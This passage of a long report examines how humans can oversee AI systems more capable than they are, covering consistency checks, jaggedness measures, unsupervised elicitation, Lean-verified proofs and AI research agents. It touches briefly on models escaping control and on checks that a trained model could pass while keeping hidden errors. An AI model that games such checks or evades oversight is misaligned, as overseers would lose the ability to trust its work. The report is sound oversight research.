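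The selection of concepts also limits the result. The researchers discarded any concept that a second network could not learn from examples, so the study does not measure how much of AlphaZero's skill is impossible to teach this way. That share could be anywhere from small to most of the skill.

Go offers broader evidence that people can learn from such programs. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes Marc Lanctot, who worked on AlphaZero, on a 2023 paper by Shin and colleagues, which found that human players had improved since AlphaGo's unconventional moves appeared. These players could test the new moves without relying on any program's evaluation, by trying them against each other and seeing who won.

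### Mistakes a novice can prove

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) starts from the observation that two answers can contradict each other even if nobody knows which is right. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one number must be wrong.

They applied this to Leela Chess Zero, an engine far stronger than any person. Leela rates each position from −1, a certain loss, to 1, a certain win. A novice can't say what the rating should be, but knows from the rules that some pairs of positions deserve the same one:

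- Without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing.
- If a player has only one legal move, making it doesn't change who should win.
- Swapping the two sides' positions should leave the rating the same for whoever has the move.

The fourth check compares ratings before and after Leela's recommended move. Since the rating already assumes best play, it should hardly change. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the two ratings differed by more than a given amount.

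| Check | Cases tested | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5 | 0.2 | 0.03 |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.4 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |

A difference of 0.5 is large. It equals a quarter of a point in the expected result, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move allowed White to force checkmate.

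Large contradictions are rare, as expected of such a strong engine, and the boards in the first row were artificial positions that seldom occur in real games. When Fluri and colleagues gave Leela eight times as much search, the number of failures fell only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. They also used an algorithm that gradually altered positions to make the contradictions worse. With Leela on a stronger setting, this raised the share of rotated boards with a difference above 0.5 from 0.05% to between 0.2% and 0.5%, so random testing had understated how badly Leela could fail, as it had with KataGo.

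The method also works outside games. In 2023, GPT-4's forecasts for an event and its opposite, which should add up to 100%, were off by more than 20 points for 10.9% of questions. When GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, it refused 78 whom it would have released if their criminal records had been worse. A person can object to that contradiction without a theory of justice, but it doesn't show whether the suspect should go free.

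*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) adds further rules from probability theory. One of them says that for any two events P and Q,

chance of P + chance of Q = chance of at least one + chance of both

Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 40% for Saturday and 30% for Sunday, with a 60% chance of at least one wet day and a 20% chance of two. The first two figures add up to 70% and the last two to 80%. These sums should be equal, so we can tell before the weekend that at least one of the four forecasts is wrong.

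The weaker party in these tests can verify the rule and see when the model has broken it. This is a clear improvement on trusting the model's confidence, but Fluri and colleagues stress that a model that passes may still be wrong. For example, a Go program that misjudged rings of stones the same way however the board was turned would always pass the rotation test.

Training a model to pass the known checks may not help either. When the researchers prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large contradictions between its answers to the two fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but large differences between its answers to reworded versions of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The researchers consider this only slight evidence, because they changed the prompt and did not retrain the model. If the pattern held under training, a developer could remove every contradiction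 people had thought to test for and leave the others in place.

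## Uneven abilities of current models, and how to measure them

A Go program only plays Go, so its match record describes most of what it can do. A language model writes programs, drafts contracts and explains test results. It can be far better than its overseer at one of these tasks and worse at another, and an average score doesn't show which tasks those are.

The term "jagged" for such profiles comes from a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues described a "jagged technological frontier". According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), AI substantially improved the consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. How hard a task seemed to people did not predict whether AI could do it. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already noted in 1988 that computers needed relatively little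 computation for high-level reasoning and a great deal for basic perception.

Performance can also be uneven within one kind of task. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists findings that larger models sometimes do worse on a test than smaller ones, that more reasoning can lower accuracy, and that performance can collapse as problems get harder.

Such failures are difficult for an overseer to anticipate. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked three leading models of late 2025 to write a web application for practising chess endgames in which one move gives checkmate. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for a board with draggable pieces, but they couldn't reliably complete the task, mostly because the endgames were invalid. In one, it was White's turn to move although Black was already in check. Newer models may well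 get this right, as Mineault and colleagues say. But a reviewer who assumed that anyone able to program the board would also check the positions would not have looked for mistakes there.

### Scoring a profile against people

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure jaggedness. Their paper, from Google DeepMind, starts with a list of tasks, which could represent mental abilities such as memory, practical skills such as coding, or whatever people actually use the model for. Researchers then need the average and the spread of human scores on each task. If *x* is the model's score, *μ* the human average and *σ* the human standard deviation, the model's z-score is

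z = (x − μ) / σ

A z-score of 2 means the model scored two standard deviations above the human average, or in roughly the top 2% of people if human scores follow a normal curve.

A program that multiplies ten-digit numbers would have such a high z-score that this one task would outweigh all the others, and if no human can do a task, the formula divides by zero. Morris and colleagues therefore suggest clipping each z-score at a limit *C*. If *C* is 3, for example, anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. The limit could also be based on a percentile, such as 2.3 for the top 1% of people.

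The jaggedness index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores. For *N* tasks with an average z-score of *z̄*,

J = √( (1/N) × Σ (z<sub>i</sub> − z̄)² )

The index measures only how much a model's standing relative to people varies from task to task. A model that is two standard deviations better than people at everything has an index of 0, and so does a model that is average at everything. A model with the same strengths and weaknesses as the human baseline also counts as smooth, even though people's abilities are uneven.

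The worked example in the paper compares two Google models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 15 questions, and on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles:

| | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z-score | Gemini 3 Pro | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (points out of 15) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Visual reasoning (%) | 64.2 | 22.8 | 41 | −1.02 | 75 | 0.47 |
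| Average z-score | | | | 0.49 | | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | | 1.50 | | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the z-scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that is (1.99 + 1.02) / 2, or about 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's index is lower because it improved more on the puzzles than on the mathematics. Morris and colleagues claim only that the two tasks illustrate the method, and two tasks provide little evidence about whether Gemini 3 Pro is smoother overall.

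The index in this example also depends heavily on the comparison group. The human mathematics scores come from people strong enough to enter the competition, whom the paper treats as experts, whereas the human puzzle scores represent average people. Average adults would do so badly at AIME that Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score against them would presumably reach the limit of 3. Its index would then be about 2.0 instead of 1.5 for the same answers.

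The tests' maximum scores also limit the index. A perfect score gives a z-score of 2.50 on AIME and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1. A model that answered every question on both tests correctly would have an index of about 0.47, because the human average is 42% of full marks on AIME but 64% on ARC-AGI-1, which leaves less room above it on ARC-AGI-1. As models approach full marks, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did with 98% on ARC-AGI-1, their index for these two tests has to approach 0.47. It would fall even if their abilities beyond the tests were becoming more uneven.

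### One overseer instead of a population

Comparing a model with a population can help a government judge how it might affect jobs. To plan oversight, the better comparison is with the person who will check the work. If the overseer has taken the same tests, the gap on each task is

gap = (model's score − overseer's score) / σ

This equals the model's z-score minus the overseer's, before any clipping. The human average cancels out, so using experts or average adults as the baseline makes no difference as long as *σ* stays the same.

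Suppose a model analyses the results of a drug trial, and a company can have either a data analyst or a pharmacologist check the analysis. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Task | Model | Analyst | Pharmacologist | Gap to analyst | Gap to pharmacologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| Programming | 2.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 | +1.5 | +3.0 |
| Pharmacology | 0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | +1.0 | −2.0 |
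| Average | 1.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

On average, the model is one standard deviation ahead of each overseer. It outperforms the analyst at everything, but the pharmacologist is far better than the model at pharmacology and could correct it if it misjudged how long a drug stays in the blood. The jaggedness index of the gaps is 0.4 for the analyst, which is fairly smooth, and 2.2 for the pharmacologist, which is very jagged.

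If the company employs both and gives each task to whoever is better at it, the gaps are +0.5, +1.5 and −2.0. This is better than using either person alone, but the company would still have no programming reviewer as good as the model. The tasks may also differ in importance. If the trial's conclusion depends on one statistical choice, the pharmacologist's advantage will not help much.

A tool for filling in such a table partly exists. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) chose 18 capabilities, such as working memory and understanding what other people think. They rated how much of each capability a test question demands, from 0 to 5, and estimated the level at which a system starts to fail. By their analogy, knowing that an athlete can jump two metres predicts her next jump better than knowing that she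 cleared 85% of her attempts. Across the six AI systems they profiled, scores differed more between capabilities than between model families. They also asked 410 employees in six occupational fields which capabilities their work requires, so a company could weight the tasks by importance.

In principle, people could answer a selection of the same questions and get a profile on the same scale. But one person can answer only a limited number, so an individual overseer's profile would be much less precise than a model's.

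Another difficulty is that these scores measure how well somebody does a task, while an overseer has to judge the work. People can sometimes judge work that is better than their own, as the raters of OpenAI's Reddit summaries did. For oversight, it would be more useful to plant mistakes in the model's work and record how many the analyst and the pharmacologist each find. Prunty and colleagues point out that a less accurate system whose failures follow a known pattern can be easier to use than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably. An overseer who knows the pattern can concentrate on the weak points, even if they are no better than the model anywhere else.

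Whether AI agents or human experts score higher can also depend on the time allowed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites results from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research engineering tasks. With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the agents. Stanford's AI Index reported these figures in 2025, and newer agents can work productively for much longer. These results still show why a profile should state a time limit for both sides.

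### The profile in late 2026

The best models' scores now range from nearly perfect to well short of that. The first four rows of this table are for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and the last is for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November:

| Test | What it requires | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics | 98 |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | working out the rules of small games | 99.9 |
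| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | the same | 62.7 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | operating a computer | 72.6 |
| AA-AnalystAgent | answering questions from spreadsheets and reports, correctly on all five attempts | 62.5 |

OpenAI reported the mathematics and computer-use scores, and ARC Prize measured the 62.7%. ARC Prize also recorded the higher score, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article on the model's two results. The last figure comes from OpenAI, as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

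These percentages can't be turned into a jaggedness index, because there are no human averages and standard deviations for the same tests under the same conditions. A score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 could be above or below what an office worker would get. On FrontierMath Tier 4, most people would score zero, so a z-score would mainly reflect where the researchers set the limit.

The two results for ARC-AGI-3 come from the same model. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test, and it controls what the model can still see of its earlier moves. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter lets the model use its developer's memory features.

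OpenAI had found the same effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model did poorly on ARC-AGI-3, although OpenAI credited it with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level of one of the games. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of that game when OpenAI's harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and compressed old material to make room for new.

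The apparent weakness in reasoning was therefore partly a failure of elicitation, because the model had a latent ability that two settings brought out. An overseer who had relied on the leaderboard would have underestimated the model. The lower score still describes what the model does in a product without those settings. Morris and colleagues suggest measuring jaggedness both for the model alone and for the whole system, including its tools and interface. For oversight, measuring the whole system matters more, provided that researchers repeat the measurement whenever the system changes.

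The AA-AnalystAgent score measures consistency by counting only the questions that a model answers correctly in all five attempts. One assignment is to work out from expenditure reports how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62.5%. Its accuracy on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5%, if it always got the other questions wrong, to 92.5%, if it got each of them wrong only once in five attempts. An overseer who ran the model several times and compared the answers could detect only the mistakes that the model makes some of the time.

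Overall rankings hide differences between models as well as within them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, with a score of 65. However, OpenAI reports that its GPT-6.2 Astra completed more than twice as many legal assignments to the required standard as Fable 5.2 and scored 5.5 points higher on a test of professional work. The scores on the professional work test covered different numbers of tasks, 122 for Astra and 113 for Fable, and developers are likely to choose comparisons that favour their own models.

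Models' abilities are even more uneven in physical work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2026 finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. A production line presents similar parts in similar positions all day, while kitchens vary. Anyone listing "robotics" in a profile of abilities would have to specify whether they mean household tasks or production-line work.

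### Success half the time and four times in five

For longer tasks, the research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, which is 50% in the best-known version. By this measure, the horizon grew from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true figure for Mythos could be higher.

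An overseer usually needs a model that succeeds more than half the time. Mineault and colleagues found that, from GPT-4 to Mythos, the horizon at 80% success stayed at about a fifth of the horizon at 50%. For Mythos, this implies an 80% horizon of about three hours. Even on tasks of that length, 20% of attempts would fail, and someone would have to identify the failures.

The ratio also gives a hint about how models fail. Suppose a task consists of many small steps and the model has the same chance of ruining it at each one. With a 2% risk per step, it would complete 11 steps about 80% of the time and 34 steps about 50% of the time. The ratio would be 0.32, whatever the risk per step, because

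log 0.8 / log 0.5 ≈ 0.32

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 had ratios of about this size. A newer model's ratio of 0.2 means that its success falls off more slowly as tasks get longer. A task can become five times longer before the model's success rate drops from 80% to 50%. For people, the ratio is about 0.04, so the task can become about 25 times longer.

Mineault and colleagues think people's performance drops less than models' on longer tasks because people notice when something has gone wrong and change their approach. On this view, newer models complete longer tasks mainly because they make fewer mistakes per step, and they are still worse than people at recovering from mistakes.

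The human figure has other possible explanations. If the people tested differed widely in skill, some would finish even long tasks and others would fail short ones, so the combined success rate would fall slowly with task length even if nobody was good at recovering. A low ratio is also not always an advantage. A group of people with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a ratio of 0.04 would have an 80% horizon of only about 40 minutes, much shorter than Mythos's. In that case, the people would do better on very long tasks and the model on short ones.

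### Definitions that require breadth

When a system is very strong at some tasks and very weak at others, the question arises of whether to call it generally intelligent. Companies and researchers use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a system with roughly the breadth of human ability, but they differ in how they treat weaknesses.

OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that the company considered GPT-6 Astra the likely beginning of AGI. But EconoTimes noted that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, its own test of professional tasks. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, but this comparison doesn't show whether either model outperforms people.

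*Levels of AGI*, an earlier paper by Morris and others, grades systems from "emerging" to "superhuman". To count as "competent" AGI, a system must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues now describe each level as a minimum that a system can exceed in some abilities, so its weak points decide its level. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) compare systems with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition and weight the areas equally in a total score.

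Suppose a system performs at expert level in nine of the ten areas but can't remember anything from one day to the next. It would score 90% under the approach of Hendrycks and colleagues. If it had to meet a minimum in every area, its lack of memory would keep it at the lowest level. It might count as AGI by OpenAI's definition if employers could organise most work around daily written notes.

In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for AGI at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, because current models already exceed people in many respects. To count as artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do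 so across virtually all areas of human activity.

None of these thresholds marks the point at which oversight becomes difficult, because they depend on a system's whole profile and a reviewer needs to know how it performs on the particular tasks under review. The forgetful expert in the example might fall short of AGI because of its memory and still write proofs that no available reviewer could check. Conversely, a system could be slightly better than the median person at everything and pose little difficulty for a team of specialists.

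### Will the profile become smoother?

Morris and colleagues expect AI systems to remain jagged. A simple model by Gans shows how they could stay jagged even as everything improves. He compares what a system knows to the pylons of a bridge. Between pylons, the system has to guess from what it knows on either side, and longer spans are more dangerous. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But 80% of the bridge's length is in the long spans, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. Users therefore encounter a system's weaknesses more often than a count of its gaps would suggest.

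Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 metres. The crossing is safer, but people still spend 80% of it on the long spans, so the relative unevenness is the same. Gans offers this as one reason surprising failures persist as test scores rise. The example also shows that relative unevenness may stop mattering. If a user tolerates an average span underfoot of up to 6 metres, the first bridge is too dangerous. On the second, the average is 3.4 metres, so the user can cross without knowing where the pylons are.

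Mineault and colleagues' steady ratio of 0.2 fits the view that jaggedness persists, since the shape of the curve stayed the same while the time horizon grew 240-fold. But they don't think jaggedness has to continue. They attribute it to missing training data. People write down what they concluded but seldom how they noticed a mistake or decided to start again. Recordings of eye movements, brain activity and people thinking aloud might supply this information, but nobody has yet collected such data on the necessary scale, so the proposal is still untested.

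ARC-AGI-3 is the best recent evidence that models can improve quickly at tasks they were bad at. When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, no frontier model scored more than about half a percent. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness. But this was one test, and an obvious target for developers once it was public. Weaknesses that no popular test measures may get less attention. Morris and colleagues also acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced system might find and remove its own weak points, which would make uneven abilities temporary.

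Jaggedness may also depend more on the standard of comparison than on the model. Morris and colleagues call it "an inherently anthropocentric concept", because a model appears jagged only to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from ours. If tests were based on language models' abilities, people would look jagged, with excellent balance but poor memory for text.

Genewein and colleagues describe the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of ability that makes no comparison with people. It averages a system's performance over every task that a computer could set, with more weight on simpler tasks. They note that, given ideal algorithms, the score rises smoothly as computing power grows, even if the system's abilities look uneven next to a human's. This is possible because an average can rise smoothly while its parts rise at different times. Nobody can calculate the score exactly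 for a real system, and two systems with similar scores may be good at different things.

When the overseer is human, human ability is the right baseline for comparison, even if it is arbitrary. In the drug trial example, the pharmacologist can correct the model on the one task where the gap is negative, however a different kind of mind would rank the tasks. Morris and colleagues suggest that a highly jagged system may be less likely to escape control, because it still depends on people to make up for its weaknesses. But they also warn that a system with superhuman skill in a narrow field may lack the common sense to use it safely.

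The human baseline also changes, since people become more capable as their tools and education improve, as Genewein and colleagues point out. Morris and colleagues measure people without tools, but few overseers will work that way. A reviewer with a program that checks proofs, or a critic model that flags possible bugs, has different abilities from the same reviewer working alone. To measure the gap between model and overseer that matters in practice, researchers would have to test overseers with the tools they will use.

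## Work that already exceeds its overseers

Most oversight experiments deliberately create a capability gap between the model and its overseers. On some tasks this is no longer necessary, because the model already does at least part of the work better than the people supervising it. Using these tasks avoids the question of whether an artificial gap resembles a real one, but researchers still have to show that the model is better, and its overseers may be unable to tell.

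*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes internal coherence maximization (ICM), a way to train a model for a task without human labels. Weak-to-strong generalization uses flawed labels to draw out what a strong model knows, whereas in ICM the model labels the examples itself and then trains on those labels. The method starts from pretrained models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained as assistants.

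### Labels that fit together

Suppose a model has to mark four claims as true or false: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests. Logic rules out marking two opposite claims as both true, but it doesn't determine which one is true. Given a label that ranks honesty as more harmless than lying, a model that has learned what "harmless" means can predict that writing correct code is more harmless than cheating.

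ICM searches for labels that the model can predict from one another in this way. It gives each complete set of labels a score:

score = α × (sum of log P over all labels) − (number of contradictions)

Here *P* is the probability the model assigns to one label after reading all the other labelled examples, and α is a weight that starts at 50. Without the second term, the model could make every label predictable by marking everything true.

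Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm builds one up gradually:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label the model considers most likely, given the labels so far.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by *d*, it keeps the change with probability e<sup>−*d*/*T*</sup>, where *T* starts at 10 and shrinks as the search goes on.
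5. It returns to step 2, sometimes picking an example that already has a label.

At first, the algorithm has about a 61% chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by five points. After a thousand rounds, the chance is about 2%. Accepting such changes early helps it recover from a bad start. In one test, accuracy fell only moderately when all the initial labels were wrong.

Wen and colleagues tested ICM with Llama 3 models on four tasks. The table compares it with training on other labels, as percentages of correct answers:

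| Task | Other labels | Accuracy with other labels | Accuracy with ICM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem right? | correct answers | 78.1 | 77.0 |
| Is this answer to a question true? | correct answers | 92.0 | 90.9 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | correct answers | 80.5 | 79.7 |
| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | one person's choice per pair | 65.5 | 68.0 |

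The researchers thought the results looked too good, so they deleted the correct labels from the data files and ran the method again. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model.

On the last task, ICM did better than training on human labels. But the answer key was the majority vote of four people, so this doesn't show that the model judges helpfulness better than people do.

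### Guessing who wrote a blog post

On the blog task, a model outperformed people. Each question pairs a post by a man with a post by a woman and asks which is which. Five freelancers, all native speakers with extensive experience in reading and writing, were right on 60% of 100 test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The model trained with ICM was right about 80% of the time. When the researchers instead prompted the model with examples the freelancers had labelled, its accuracy was much lower, because only 53.8% of those labels were correct.

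Wen and colleagues call the model "strongly superhuman" at this task. They compared it with five freelancers, but a specialist in identifying authors might do better.

The researchers could measure the model's lead only because the bloggers had stated their own gender. Suppose they had used the freelancers' answers as the key instead. If the model is right 80% of the time, the freelancers are right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on

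0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

of the pairs. The better judge would have scored 56%, and a model that copied every one of the freelancers' mistakes would have scored 100%.

Without the bloggers' own statements, an overseer could have checked little except whether the model contradicted itself. The freelancers' labels would have passed that check, although many of them were wrong.

### What the model cannot know by itself

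ICM can draw out only concepts that the model already has and readily applies to the task. To demonstrate this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. The model did no better than guessing. The researchers therefore expect people to keep writing the principles a model should follow and checking that it interprets them as intended.

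In a larger test, the researchers trained two assistants based on Claude Sonnet 4, one using a reward model trained on ICM's labels and the other using a reward model trained on human labels. The first assistant scored higher on chat and safety, the second scored higher on mathematics and programming, and their averages were about the same. Another Anthropic reward model scored them, so the result doesn't show that people would rate the assistants equally. When the researchers tested the two reward models directly, the one trained on 5,000 human labels was more accurate on average.

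The forum post *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* tested simpler methods on the same datasets. Unsupervised training did about as well as training on correct labels with about 2,000 examples, but fell behind with about 30,000. The post attributes this to the larger set of correct labels teaching the model something new, which elicitation cannot do. It also says there is no strong reason to expect these simple methods to elicit superhuman knowledge, because they could settle on a human belief that is widespread, consistent and wrong.

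*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains why coherent labels are often correct. Many sets of labels would fit a few known facts, and choosing the set that is most natural under the pretrained model rules out most of the arbitrary ones. The model is a good guide because it has learned from more data than anything else available. This argument is strongest where human writing is mostly right and weaker on questions that people have consistently got wrong, which are where a superhuman model would be most useful.

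*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested a related danger, in which the data contain a pattern that is easier for the model to detect than truth. In one dataset, some answers to maths problems agree with the user and others don't, so a model could sort them by agreement and produce perfectly coherent labels. Every method tested did worse on such data, and combining several models helped only partly. The paper concludes that earlier tests may have been too optimistic because their datasets were unusually clean, and warns that a method could fail without anyone noticing where nobody has correct labels.

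In a forum comment, Wen argues that elicitation and scalable oversight are separate problems, and that elicitation could work for superhuman models. The blog task supports both points, because ICM drew out an ability that the freelancers lacked but gave them no way to confirm that it had.

### What a proof checker settles

A guess about a blogger's gender can be checked against an existing record, but an open mathematical problem has no known answer, so people have to check the proof instead.

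On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Most results followed one fixed procedure and used an average of as much computation as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science.

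A correct and original proof of an open problem is something no mathematician had produced, so in one sense the comparison group is everyone. How impressive this is depends on how many people had tried. OpenAI had published ten earlier results in August, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports the company's statement that the main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. Some of the 372 families may concern problems few people had worked on. The success rate would be about 9% if each family solved one problem, but it is uncertain because a family can contain several results and OpenAI published only those it considered significant.

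Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes both the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms and theorems already proved. A person who trusts that program doesn't have to follow the argument, however long or strange it is, so for these proofs it doesn't matter that the model is more capable than its overseers.

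People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they wanted. Take the twin prime conjecture, which holds that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A correct version is:

- For every number *n*, there is a prime *p* greater than *n* such that *p* + 2 is also prime.

If the author leaves out "greater than *n*", the statement becomes trivial, since 3 and 5 are such a pair whatever *n* is. Lean would accept the proof, and a careless reader might believe the model had solved a famous problem. An author can make a similar mistake by defining a term wrongly or adding an assumption that nothing satisfies. Lean also lets authors add their own axioms or leave a step unproved, although it can list any that a proof relies on.

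Reading a theorem's statement is much easier than finding its proof. A mathematician who could never prove the twin prime conjecture could spot words missing from its statement in a minute. Statements that rest on long chains of specialised definitions take more work to read, but the reader still only needs to know what the theorem means.

A proof checker also doesn't establish whether a result is new, important or properly credited. In *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000*, Vidmar (2026) reports that two mathematicians recognised their own uncited arguments in the August proofs. If a decisive idea came from earlier human work, the proof may still be valid, but the model's lead over mathematicians may be smaller than it seems.

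### Checks on the 722 manuscripts

About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). If each family has one main result, experts can concentrate on the statement for about 156 results but must follow the whole argument for about 216.

Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reported. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI revised another 14. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the company found the problems in an internal audit and had published about half of the results without full verification.

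The 17 corrected or withdrawn manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. This figure covers only what one company's audit had found by the next day, so it is not an estimate of how many manuscripts contain errors. Lean reliably catches sign errors in formalised proofs, so the results without a Lean version deserve more suspicion.

International Business Times reported that mathematicians had not confirmed the claims about famous problems, and that the advisory group OpenAI consulted had not endorsed the findings. A later Mint article, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, still described the papers as awaiting independent scrutiny. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* notes that the advisory group had also urged AI companies to disclose their prompts, but OpenAI did not publish the prompts it used.

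Unclear writing hindered one early attempt to check the work. Melissa Lee described the attempt in The Conversation, and 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) relayed her account. A senior colleague of hers tried to read a manuscript on a problem he had long found interesting, but it was so unclear that he would have rejected it at once if a journal had sent it to him. When Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the best-known claims, the output described it as a serious hallucination. This is weak evidence against the proof, since a model that could not have found it may also be unable to judge it.

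OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the model with the mathematical arguments in the August results. People helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and took responsibility for their correctness. The model was better than people at finding arguments, but people could still judge whether a statement was the intended one, whether a result mattered, and whether the explanation was understandable.

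### Research graded by the people who had already done it

Mathematics has a checker that works however clever the argument is, but most research does not. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, therefore relied on the best human judges they could find. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

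One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a tabular model was trained on. The agents had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and GPUs for experiments. The findings were not online, so the agents could not look them up.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. The organisers stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

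The original authors nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and gave up on them quickly. On the question about tables, the agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this argument "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

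The agents' AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again with a better experiment, although both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The AI reviewers might make useful overseers, or they might reject everything. Kirgis and colleagues could not tell which, because neither paper deserved acceptance.

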